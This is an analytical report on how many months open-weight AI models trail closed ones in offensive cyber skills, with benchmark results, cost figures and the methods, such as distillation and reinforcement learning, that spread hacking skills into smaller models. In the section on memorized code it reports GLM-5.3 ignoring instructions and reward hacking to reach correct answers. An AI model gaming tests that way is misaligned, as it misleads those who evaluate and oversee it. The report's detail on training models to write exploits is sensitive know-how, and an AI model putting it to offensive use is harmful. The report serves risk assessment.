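AISI's figures suggest that the lag has shortened. Open-weight models from January to September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind, and the two from spring 2026 were 4 and 5 months behind on the short tasks. Changes to the tests are probably not the main explanation, because AISI used 70 tasks from its full set of 96 so that it could compare new results with old ones.

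Chance is harder to rule out. AISI gives only a range for 2025 and does not list the models behind it. If it tested four open-weight models that year and the typical lag did not change afterwards, there would be a 1 in 15 chance that the two models from 2026 had the shortest lags of the six. The chance would be 1 in 10 with three earlier models and 1 in 21 with five. The two results from 2026 are also not fully independent, since each depends on the release date of an Anthropic model and the two Anthropic models came out only ten weeks apart.

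Saturation could also make the lag look shorter. More than half of the 70 tasks need no more than three years' experience, and strong models from both groups may solve nearly all of them. GLM-5.2 also matched Opus 4.6 on the expert tasks, which is evidence against this explanation. However, there are only eight expert tasks, and five attempts at each give 40 results per model. At a success rate of around 50 percent, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way even if every attempt were independent, so a real difference between the models could easily go unnoticed.

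NIST's independent scores from 2025 suggest different lags on different benchmarks. On CVE-Bench, Claude Opus 4 scored 67 percent, while Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the best open-weight model in the comparison, scored 51 percent. Kimi K2 Thinking came out in November 2025, 168 days after Opus 4, so the lag at Opus 4's level was more than five and a half months, consistent with AISI's figures for that year. On Cybench, however, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, released in August 2025, scored 50 percent, slightly above the 47 percent of Opus 4, which was 75 days older. Opus 4 was not necessarily the first closed model at that level, so the true lag may have been longer. Even so, the 2025 results varied more than a range of 6 to 10 months suggests.

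The lag in general ability has not narrowed in the same way. Epoch AI put the average lag on its general index at 3 months, or about 7 points, in October 2025, and at 4 months, or 8 points, by May 2026. This change is too small to show that the lag grew, but it does not support the idea that open-weight models are catching up in general ability. Raschka finds no steady trend over a longer period. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

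The lag in months can also shrink while the difference in ability stays the same. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber time horizons fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The middle of AISI's range for the lag in 2025 was 8 months, which is one doubling at the slower rate. At the faster rate, a model one doubling behind trails by 4.7 months, which is about the lag AISI measured in 2026.

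This calculation is rough, but faster progress across the entire field could explain the whole drop in the lag. Open-weight models may be as far behind in ability as before, yet reach each level sooner. Defenders would still have less time to prepare, but if this explanation is right, a slowdown at the frontier would lengthen the lag again.

The lag probably fell by a few months between 2025 and early 2026, but no results yet, including those since July, show that it has kept falling. AISI measured a shorter lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro on its new networks than for GLM-5.2 on its older one, but the networks and their defences had changed, and AISI does not claim that the lag has shrunk further.

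### Comparison with general ability

GLM-5.2 is the easiest model to compare, because several groups tested it on both cyber and general tasks. AISI and CAISI both measured a cyber lag of a little over four months. Its general lag depends heavily on the index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis and finds that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.2, a model six months older, on CAISI's general scale, and about seven months behind on Epoch AI's general index. The cyber lag falls within this range, so there is no sign that GLM-5.2 was unusually far behind on cyber.

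Moonshot's models seem to lag further behind closed models on cyber than in general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on Raschka's general measure but at least four months behind on AISI's simulated networks. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in general ability, but its average progress through AISI's main simulated network was close to that of Opus 4.6, which was almost six months older.

The Decoder offers a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness. Developers sometimes train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive requests, so a set of Claude's answers would contain few examples of these skills. A model trained on it could become good at ordinary programming without becoming as good at writing exploits. The test scores cannot confirm this hypothesis about Kimi K3's training. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weakness may also reflect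 Moonshot's decision to reduce the model's exploit-writing ability before release.

The lag also varies between skills outside cyber. On Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months in September 2026. A general lag of three or four months is therefore a poor substitute for measuring cyber skill directly, and it can be either too long or too short.

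### What the open-weight models cost to run

The open-weight models that AISI tested were much cheaper than the older closed models they matched. AISI compared the cost of tasks that both models in a pair solved on every attempt:

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

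GLM-5.2 cost about 40 percent as much as its counterpart, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about 2 percent. A full run against a simulated network cost $1.19 with V4-Pro and roughly $85 with either Claude model.

AISI calculated these figures from the developers' advertised prices for their own services, but it ran the open-weight models through other providers, so real costs may differ. The figures also cover only tasks that both models in each pair solve reliably, which are likely to be the easier ones. On harder tasks, a model uses more tokens and fails more often, so each success costs more. The two pairs also solved different sets of tasks, so the $15.17 for Opus 4.6 and the $12.50 for Opus 4.5 do not show which is cheaper.

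Low prices can make up for some missing ability, because an attacker can afford more attempts. For the price of running Opus 4.5 on one task, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro 44 times. If each attempt independently had a 5 percent chance of success, 44 attempts would produce at least one success about 90 percent of the time. In practice the gain would be smaller, since a model often fails repeatedly for the same reason. AISI's short-task comparison gives every model five attempts regardless of price, so it does not capture this advantage.

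### These models still need servers

None of these results come from a home computer. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on cloud servers with Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 cards, which are made for data centres. Kimi K3 is even larger, at 2.8 trillion parameters according to Maier, and Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on the same base. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would take up 1,400 GB, which would require 44 gaming cards with 32 GB of memory each.

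The lags measured so far therefore cover only the time it takes the best open-weight models to match closed models, not the additional time before a model that fits on consumer hardware can do the same.

Offensive cyber skills could reach the best open-weight models quickly and still take a long time to reach consumer hardware. Kimi K3 has nearly four times as many parameters as GLM-5.3. If open-weight developers keep pace with closed models partly by building larger models, the skills will still reach open-weight models that run on servers within months, but those models will be harder to shrink enough to fit on a graphics card.

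## The lag for each kind of cyber capability

The lag of four to seven months for the best open-weight models covers skills that spread at different speeds. Open-weight models caught up fastest at reproducing known software flaws, where GLM-5.3 was at most a few months behind. They took almost five months to roughly match Claude Mythos Preview at writing exploits for a browser engine. The lag on network attacks ranged from under four months to almost nine, depending on the test. A forecast of when models on home computers will be able to write exploits therefore has to start from the lag for exploits rather than the overall lag.

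### Finding flaws

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built CyberGym, the benchmark for reproducing known flaws, from 188 open-source projects. The flaws all became public between January 2017 and April 2025. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent and Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

The lag at 83.8 percent was two to three months, or longer if a closed model older than Mythos 5 had already reached that score. The two scores differ by only about 11 tasks, which could easily be chance, so it is safest to treat the models as equal.

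CyberGym can no longer show much of a gap, because Z.ai's models have quickly approached its practical maximum of around 95 percent. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the IT company noze, lists the scores Z.ai submitted to the public leaderboard for earlier versions: 23.5 percent for GLM-4.7, 43.2 percent for GLM-5 and 68.7 percent for GLM-5.1. Scores also depend on how much the model is told about the flaw beforehand. One agent running OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 solved 3 percent of the tasks with the least information and 17 percent with the most.

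Some independent evidence supports a short lag. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes tests by two security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, in which GLM-5.2 was on par with leading US models at finding flaws.

Reproducing a known flaw is easier than discovering a new one. CyberGym reports a separate search for unknown flaws that produced 759 crashes in 60 projects, but manual checking confirmed only 9 new flaws. The lag for this harder skill has to be estimated from real discoveries, which are difficult to date. Claude Opus 4.6 had found unknown flaws in Firefox by March 2026. GLM-5.3, which became available in late August, found one in the same browser during tests that autumn. These two cases are five to six months apart, but earlier models of either kind may have made similar discoveries.

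Z.ai's public register of flaws does not help much with the dating. By 18 August it listed 2,436 findings, of which Z.ai had disclosed only 53. Outside groups submitted most of the findings, with 56 percent coming from one security company, Clouditera. The totals combine the work of many participants, so they do not show what GLM-5.3 found without human help.

### Writing exploits

ExploitBench measures exploit-writing in the most detail. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8, the patch, and 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it can. Sixteen capability flags mark its progress. A model earns the lowest flags by reaching the faulty code and crashing V8, the middle ones by reading or changing memory that should be off limits, and the highest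 by running code of the attacker's choice. CAISI scores each model by the percentage of all available flags it earned.

A program awards the flags without human judgment. According to Cheng and colleagues, whose post appears in Chinese translation on jixiaxue 知识库 (2026), the program repeats each advanced exploit with the computer's memory arranged differently, so an exploit that worked only by luck will fail. However, a model can also earn flags by exploiting a different bug from the intended one. Depending on the model, 36 to 83 percent of captured flags came from the intended bug. Either bug would be useful to an attacker, but a high score does not prove that a model can exploit whichever bug it is given.

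In the first results, Mythos Preview exploited 21 of the 41 flaws to run code of its choice, while GPT-5.5 did so with 2, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. Every model in Cheng and colleagues' comparison could reach or trigger the flaws, but they differed in what they could do next.

Open-weight models were still far behind the leading US models in early summer. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 captured 21.4 percent of the flags and Mythos Preview captured 57.2 percent. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent in the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI in July, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 percent, and the leading US models averaged 76.2 percent. GLM-5.2's scores on the two tests differ by three points, so small differences between separate tests mean little.

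Kimi K3's 32 percent came entirely from partial progress. It did not use any of the 41 flaws to run code of its choice, while the leading US models did so with an average of 20. An attacker would still have needed a person or a better model to finish the exploit.

GLM-5.3 could finish some of them, succeeding in 50 of Anthropic's 410 attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. These figures count individual attempts, about ten per flaw. Mythos Preview's earlier figure of 21 out of 41 is a much higher rate because it counts every flaw that the model exploited at least once.

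CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models. Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested how well the model writes exploits. Its results, published on 30 October, show that GLM-5.3 is more than twice as capable at this as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The lag at Mythos Preview's level on ExploitBench was therefore a little under five months. GLM-5.3 scored only 54.4 percent by Z.ai's own count, so the first open-weight model that could plausibly have matched the leading US models' 76.2 percent is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November. Ament and colleagues wrote in October that Moonshot's early figures suggested it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. The US models had reached 76.2 percent by 23 July, so the lag at that level was at least 104 days.

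The lag looks longer on a wider range of software. *ExploitGym* has 898 tasks covering ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8. In each task, the model gets an input that triggers a flaw and has to turn it into a working exploit. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, or 17 percent, and GPT-5.5 solved 120, or 13 percent. Z.ai used a version with 869 tasks and a two-hour limit. GLM-5.3 solved 105 of those, or 12 percent, while Claude Fable 5 solved 181 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 216.

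GLM-5.3 was therefore close to GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym but clearly below Mythos Preview. If the two sets of results are comparable, no known open-weight model matched Mythos Preview before Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the lag is at least 211 days, or almost seven months. More time per task might have raised GLM-5.3's score and shortened the lag. Even so, matching a closed model on one browser engine is weak evidence that an open-weight model can match it on other software.

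### Using published fixes

Epoch AI's Firefox study tested whether GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes into exploits before the fixes reached users. Mozilla labels these fixes as ordinary improvements to draw less attention to them. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 a copy of the current Firefox version, some simple tools and the information that was public on the day of that version's release. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the researchers first told the model to look for fixes that the current version lacked, and gave it no further help.

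The model had to work out which changes were security fixes, choose which flaws to exploit and build a web page that would steal a file from anyone who opened the page. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attempt had a limit of 48 hours, and the fastest took about 12 hours.

The price of about $1,000 per version covers only the computing for a successful attack. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker would also have to pay for some preparation, though probably less than a research team testing six versions.

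Attacks on the most recent versions needed a separate, undisclosed flaw as well as a published fix. The model rediscovered this flaw in every attempt, so several of the six successes depended on it and are not independent of each other. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, and the researchers expect this to make similar attacks harder.

The same approach failed against Chrome, despite about $100,000 more of computing. Ament and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger model might succeed. The failure does help in interpreting GLM-5.3's results on ExploitBench, where it can write complete exploits for V8 alone. An attack on Chrome also has to get past the browser's other protections.

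Mythos Preview had already turned published fixes into exploits, both for Firefox and for Windows, whose source code is not public. The lag from when partners got access to Mythos Preview in April to GLM-5.3's release in late August is just under five months. The study came out in October, but anyone with the weights could have run the same attack method from the day of release. This lag is less certain than the ExploitBench lag because Anthropic and Epoch AI used different fixes and different definitions of success. The published results also cover only GLM-5.3, so an older open-weight model might have managed some of the attacks.

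### Attacking networks

The lag on AISI's 32-step network depends on whether matching a model means finishing the network once or making the same average progress. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites a March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that no public model could complete a simulated attack on a company's network, though the best got through more than half of it. Mythos Preview finished AISI's network in April, and Kimi K3 finished it once in ten attempts in July. The lag for a first completion was 111 days, counting to 27 July, the date Moonshot had set for releasing the weights.

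One success in ten attempts may be luck, because a model that finishes only 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of finishing at least once in ten. The two strongest closed models in the same comparison finished 6 and 7 times out of ten.

Average progress is a more reliable measure, and it gives a longer lag. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading US models step 28.5. Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps, so the lag at that level was almost six months. Kimi K3 was well short of the 22 steps that Mythos Preview averaged in April.

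The lag appears longer on Irregular's 13 scenarios than the four to five months for Kimi K3.1 Pro on AISI's three newer networks. The scenarios draw on real incidents and require the model to choose a route, coordinate interdependent steps and recover from failures. In the three scenarios it completed, GLM-5.3 moved from a single compromised application to internal systems, worked across several machines and repaired its own scripts. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GLM-5.3's weights were released about eight to nine months later. This comparison is loose because GPT-5.2 marked the start of the progression and may not have completed the same three scenarios.

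### Memorized code and broken instructions

Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 sometimes reached correct answers by using memorized code. Irregular had planted flaws in open-source programs for the model to find. A model that has memorized the original program can detect what changed without working out why the new code is dangerous. Irregular reviewed transcripts with the help of an AI agent and found that memorized code had contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs it examined. In some runs the memorized code provided an early clue, while in others it only supported something the model had already found.

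Those tests did not forbid using remembered code. In separate tests, the researchers told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so word for word and used the code to reach the right answer. Irregular classifies this as reward hacking, which means getting the expected result by bypassing a condition that the test depends on.

Memorization casts the most doubt on GLM-5.3's flaw-finding scores. CyberGym's flaws are old enough that they and their fixes could have been in its training data, so its score of 84.5 percent may overstate its ability on unfamiliar code, such as a company's private software. The lag is probably less distorted than the score, because Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too. If memorization helps GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 about equally, correcting for it would lower both scores but hardly change the lag between them.

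Memorization is a weaker objection to the Firefox results. Firefox versions released from mid-September onwards still lacked the fixes, and GLM-5.3's weights were already public by then, so the fixes were almost certainly too recent to be in its training data. GLM-5.3 may well have been trained on older Firefox code, as most language models are on popular open-source programs, but that would also help a real attacker using the model.

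GLM-5.3's failures to follow instructions matter more to its users than to the lag estimate. A defender who uses it to test a network needs it to stay within agreed limits, but an attacker may care only that the attack works.

### Why some skills spread faster

The lag may differ between capabilities partly because laboratories can train models quickly on tasks that a program can score. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to high scores. A program can easily detect a crash, so a laboratory can score huge numbers of attempts to find flaws without paying experts to judge them.

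GLM-5.3 shows how quickly training of this kind might work. Axios reports that Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training, the training done after a model has learned to predict text. GLM-5.3 came out about ten weeks after GLM-5.2 and solved 105 ExploitGym tasks, up from 29.

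However, automatic scoring cannot explain why exploit-writing took longer to spread than flaw-finding, because programs can score both. ExploitBench, for example, needs no human judge. Programs can also check how far a model gets through a simulated network, yet some of the longest lags are on network attacks.

This explanation is better if it accounts for how often a model succeeds at a task before training on it. A model that never completes an exploit learns nothing from a score that counts only complete exploits. Crashes are easier to produce, so training on them can start sooner. Laboratories can reduce the problem by rewarding partial progress, as ExploitBench does with flags for intermediate stages, but they first have to build tasks that measure those stages.

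The length of the task is another possible reason. A long attack gives a model more chances to fail, so a small difference in reliability can become a large difference in results. Suppose that all 32 steps of AISI's network are equally hard and that an attempt ends at the first failure. If p is the chance of completing each step, the average number of steps completed is

p + p² + … + p³²

A model that succeeds at 95.8 percent of the steps it tries would average 17 steps, as Kimi K3 did. One that succeeds at 99.3 percent would average 28.5, like the leading US models. On a task with only three such steps, the first model would succeed 88 percent of the time and the second 98 percent. The two would look fairly similar on short tasks and very different on the network, even though neither had any special weakness in attacking networks.

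The number of complete attacks is roughly consistent with this calculation. With a 95.8 percent chance of completing each step, a model would finish the network about 25 percent of the time. It would have about a one in four chance of finishing no more than once in ten attempts, as Kimi K3 did. With a 99.3 percent chance per step, it would finish about 80 percent of the time. The strongest closed models finished somewhat less often, 6 and 7 times out of ten, but the difference could be due to chance.

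Real steps vary in difficulty, though. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It probably lacked a particular skill if most of its attempts stopped at the same step, whereas accumulated errors are the more likely cause if they stopped at many different steps. AISI says it cannot tell from its results whether a model lacks cyber skill or the ability to sustain long tasks.

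Task length alone does not explain the exploit results either. Kimi K3 completed a network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, but it could not finish a single exploit on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 worked for 12 hours or more on its successful Firefox attacks, diagnosing crashes and abandoning approaches that failed. A model can make mistakes on a long task and still succeed if it notices them and tries again, and an attacker who runs the target program on their own computer can allow as many tries as the budget permits.

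Closed models' performance also varies by task. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5 percent of a set of hard capture-the-flag puzzles and Mythos Preview 65.6 percent, but Mythos Preview was well ahead on ExploitBench. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that models did much worse at parts of an attack for which they had little training data, such as working out how a compiled program functions, and at parts that required managing several processes at once. This suggests that both training and the complexity of the task affect performance.

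The most likely explanation is that a laboratory's choice of training tasks largely determines which skill a model gains first, while long tasks magnify its remaining weaknesses. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws. The company says the model is better at finding and verifying flaws than at deep exploitation or complete operations, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. If this explanation is right, the lag for a particular skill could shrink abruptly when an open-weight developer trains for it.

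### Dates for each capability

The table measures each lag from the first closed model known to have reached that level. "At least" means no open-weight model before Kimi K3.1 Pro is known to have reached that level.

| Capability and level | First closed model | First open-weight match | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reproducing known flaws: 83.8% on CyberGym | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | GLM-5.3, late August 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
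| Finding unknown flaws in Firefox | Claude Opus 4.6, by March 2026 | GLM-5.3, late August 2026 | 5 to 6 months between known cases |
| Writing V8 exploits: Mythos Preview's level on ExploitBench | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | GLM-5.3, late August 2026, very nearly | Just under 5 months |
| Writing V8 exploits: 76.2% on ExploitBench | Leading US models, by 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November 2026, at the earliest | At least 3.4 months |
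| Writing exploits for varied software: 17% on ExploitGym | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November 2026, at the earliest | At least 6.9 months, if results are comparable |
| Turning published fixes into exploits | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | GLM-5.3, late August 2026 | Just under 5 months, on different tests |
| Attacking networks: finishing AISI's 32 steps once | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | Kimi K3, 27 July 2026 | Just under 4 months |
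| Attacking networks: averaging 16 of AISI's 32 steps | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Kimi K3, 27 July 2026 | Almost 6 months |
| Attacking networks: AISI's three newer networks | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Attacking networks: progress on Irregular's scenarios | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.3, late August 2026 | About 8 to 9 months, loosely matched |

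## How distillation and post-training move skills into smaller models

The open-weight models that have come close to Claude Mythos Preview have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. To get the same skills onto a gaming card, a developer has to teach them to a much smaller model. The two main methods are distillation, in which the small model learns from a stronger model's output, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own scored attempts. Both are forms of post-training, and developers usually combine them.

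### Learning from a teacher

In distillation, a strong model, called the teacher, attempts a set of tasks. For each task, it produces either an answer or a full record of its work, including the commands it ran and their output. The developer discards the failed attempts, ideally using a program that checks the results. The student, usually a smaller model, then trains on the remaining attempts by learning to predict the teacher's text one token at a time.

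In the original version of the method, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns from more than the text. At each position, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. If p_T(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and p_S(v) is the student's, the loss at one position is

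L_match = Σ p_T(v) · log [ p_T(v) / p_S(v) ]

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Training reduces this loss, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

A simpler version uses only the token y that the teacher actually wrote:

L_text = − log p_S(y)

If the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, a student trained to match those probabilities gets all three numbers. A student trained to imitate the teacher's text gets only one of the tokens per example, so it needs many examples to learn the proportions. With unlimited text from the teacher, the same student would minimize both losses, but imitation needs more data to get there.

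Only imitation works with a closed teacher. As Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, companies that sell access to closed models do not give customers the information that matching requires. Anyone who runs an open-weight teacher can read all of its probabilities. GLM-5.3 has been available as such a teacher since late August 2026, and using it does not require an account that someone could ban. Running GLM-5.3 takes servers, but the people who download the finished student do not need them.

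DeepSeek showed in January 2025 how much a small model can learn from a larger one's output. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the output of its much larger R1, and the small model scored 62 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. That was close to the score of o1-mini, a closed model that OpenAI had released four months earlier, though o1-mini was the cheaper of two models OpenAI released that month. Each science question also needs only one answer, so the score doesn't show whether the small model could carry out a network attack, which can take hundreds of commands.

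A student model can outperform its teacher. Interconnects notes that Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, outperformed the larger Opus for a time, and credits much of this to good distillation from versions of Opus.

### Learning from its own attempts

A student model trained only to imitate never practises recovering from its own mistakes. The teacher's successful records show only the situations the teacher got into, and a weaker student will get into others. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the student makes a mistake on 2 percent of them. It finishes the task 36 percent of the time if every mistake ends the attempt, and 90 percent of the time if it can recover from nine mistakes out of ten.

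One solution is to have the student attempt the task and the teacher give its own probabilities at each point in the student's text. The student then learns what the teacher would have done at each point. This also requires access to the teacher's probabilities, so the teacher must be open-weight. A closed teacher can still grade the student's attempts or write corrections.

Reinforcement learning needs no teacher if a program can check the result. *Minerva* (2026) uses it to train models for a defensive task, the analysis of reports about cyber threats. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program gives each answer j a score r_j between 0 and 1. Training then compares each score with the rest of the group:

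A_j = (r_j − average score) / (standard deviation of the scores + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive A_j more likely and answers with a negative A_j less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an A_j of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every A_j is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

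Developers often use distillation before reinforcement learning because reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to learn from. If a model succeeds at 1 percent of its attempts, only 8 percent of groups of eight attempts will contain a success. If imitating a teacher raises its success rate to 20 percent, 83 percent of groups will. Z.ai followed this order for an earlier model. The model's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), describes post-training in which imitation was followed by several stages of reinforcement learning.

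Reinforcement learning takes more computing than distillation for each thing the student model learns, because the student has to generate every attempt itself. Interconnects estimates that generating attempts takes up most of the computing. Small models have an advantage here because they need less computing per attempt than large ones.

### Training on hacking tasks

Both methods suit cyber tasks, and the task with the most practice material is reproducing known flaws. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which describes a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, the public software-testing project OSS-Fuzz supplies tens of thousands of manually confirmed flaws, far more examples than any other security task has. This may help explain why open-weight models caught up on CyberGym before they caught up at exploit-writing.

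Scoring the attempts is hard because a large program may crash for dozens of reasons. The checking program has to tell the intended flaw from the others, and a wrong verdict teaches the model the wrong behavior. Xiaomi's team rejected AI judges because they gave different verdicts on the same answer between runs.

Two academic projects made practice material for capture-the-flag puzzles much easier to produce. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) used people's written solutions to old puzzles to generate simulated records of an agent solving them, so nobody had to run the puzzles. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) instead turned public puzzles into working practice systems, so that each attempt could be verified. Its software set up a puzzle in half a second on average, while an expert can take up to an hour to do so by hand.

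*Cyber-Zero* reports that models trained on its records closed the gap between open and proprietary models on several sets of puzzles. That gap was easier to close than it would be today, because the best closed models of mid-2025 were far weaker than Mythos Preview. Puzzles are also a limited test, since each one covers a single skill. *Cyber-Zero* also reports faults in 6 percent of the puzzles in existing benchmarks, so differences of a few points between models may mean little.

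*KaliBench* (2026) tests whether a model can write the right command for the tools in Kali Linux, an operating system made for security testing. It covers several security-trained models with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a gaming graphics card. Its automatic scores can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team of seven used 164,269 checked records of completed tasks to train open-weight models to what they consider leading cyber ability.

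### New skills on an old base model

GLM-5.3 is the clearest evidence that post-training alone can produce a large gain in cyber skill. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, with only the post-training changed, and scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench.

A comparison with Kimi K3 also suggests that training mattered more than size. Kimi K3 is much larger than GLM-5.3 and came out only a month earlier, but its ExploitBench score was 22 points lower. This evidence is weaker than the comparison with GLM-5.2 because Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 differ in their base models as well as their post-training.

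On its *GLM-5.3* page, Z.ai calls the model's cyber gains "emergent" and says they came faster than it expected. But Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws, so it was probably surprised by how far the gains extended into writing exploits.

General improvement at long tasks may explain part of that. On Terminal Bench 3.0, a test of difficult command-line work, GLM-5.3 scored 28.3 and GLM-5.2 scored 4.6. On the easier version 2.1, the scores were 88.2 and 81.0. Writing an exploit also takes many rounds of trial and correction, so a model that gets better at long programming tasks should get better at writing exploits too.

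If post-training can do the same for small models, developers won't have to wait for a better base model. They could take a model that already fits on a gaming graphics card and retrain it within weeks. The result might not be as good, because GLM-5.3 started from a base model with 753 billion parameters, and post-training may have brought out knowledge that a small base model would lack.

### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

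Gains credited to post-training may still come from distillation, which is a form of post-training. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accuses Z.ai of distilling US models for their cyber skills before releasing GLM-5.3. By Anthropic's account, Z.ai's researchers made capture-the-flag puzzles from public data on software flaws, had another US laboratory's best model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. They had first tried Anthropic's Claude Fable, but gave up on it because its cyber safeguards made the results worse.

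This is part of a broader dispute. Anthropic attributes distillation campaigns in 2026 to seven Chinese laboratories and gives the number of exchanges, meaning requests with their answers, for five of them:

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
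| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume the activity was spread over all three months. Alibaba's campaign matters most for consumer hardware because, according to Anthropic, the data helped train three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, a family that has long included versions small enough to run on a gaming graphics card.

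Anthropic had made its first accusations in February, against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company identified them. Anthropic compared network addresses and the technical details attached to requests, and in Moonshot's case these details matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. The evidence is specific, but it comes from Anthropic's own records, so outsiders cannot verify most of it.

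The US government and OpenAI have made similar accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that a White House memo in April accused Chinese organisations of such campaigns. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six companies, including Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of distilling US models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and alleged that Moonshot had used 18 US models. OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot of distillation on 30 September, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

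China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the accusations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the ministry's July reply to claims about Kimi K3 as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. CSET points out that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models while also arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. Chen and Li (2026) report the ministry's response to the September advisory in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article for the state-run Global Times. The ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard.

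Anthropic competes with these laboratories and has long supported limits on selling advanced chips to China, while the ministry is defending Chinese companies. Because both have an interest in the outcome, reporting by a news agency is useful. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and finds that Chinese organisations are using the output of US models in increasingly sophisticated ways. It is hard to deny that distillation took place, though how much it helped is a separate question.

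### How much distillation explains

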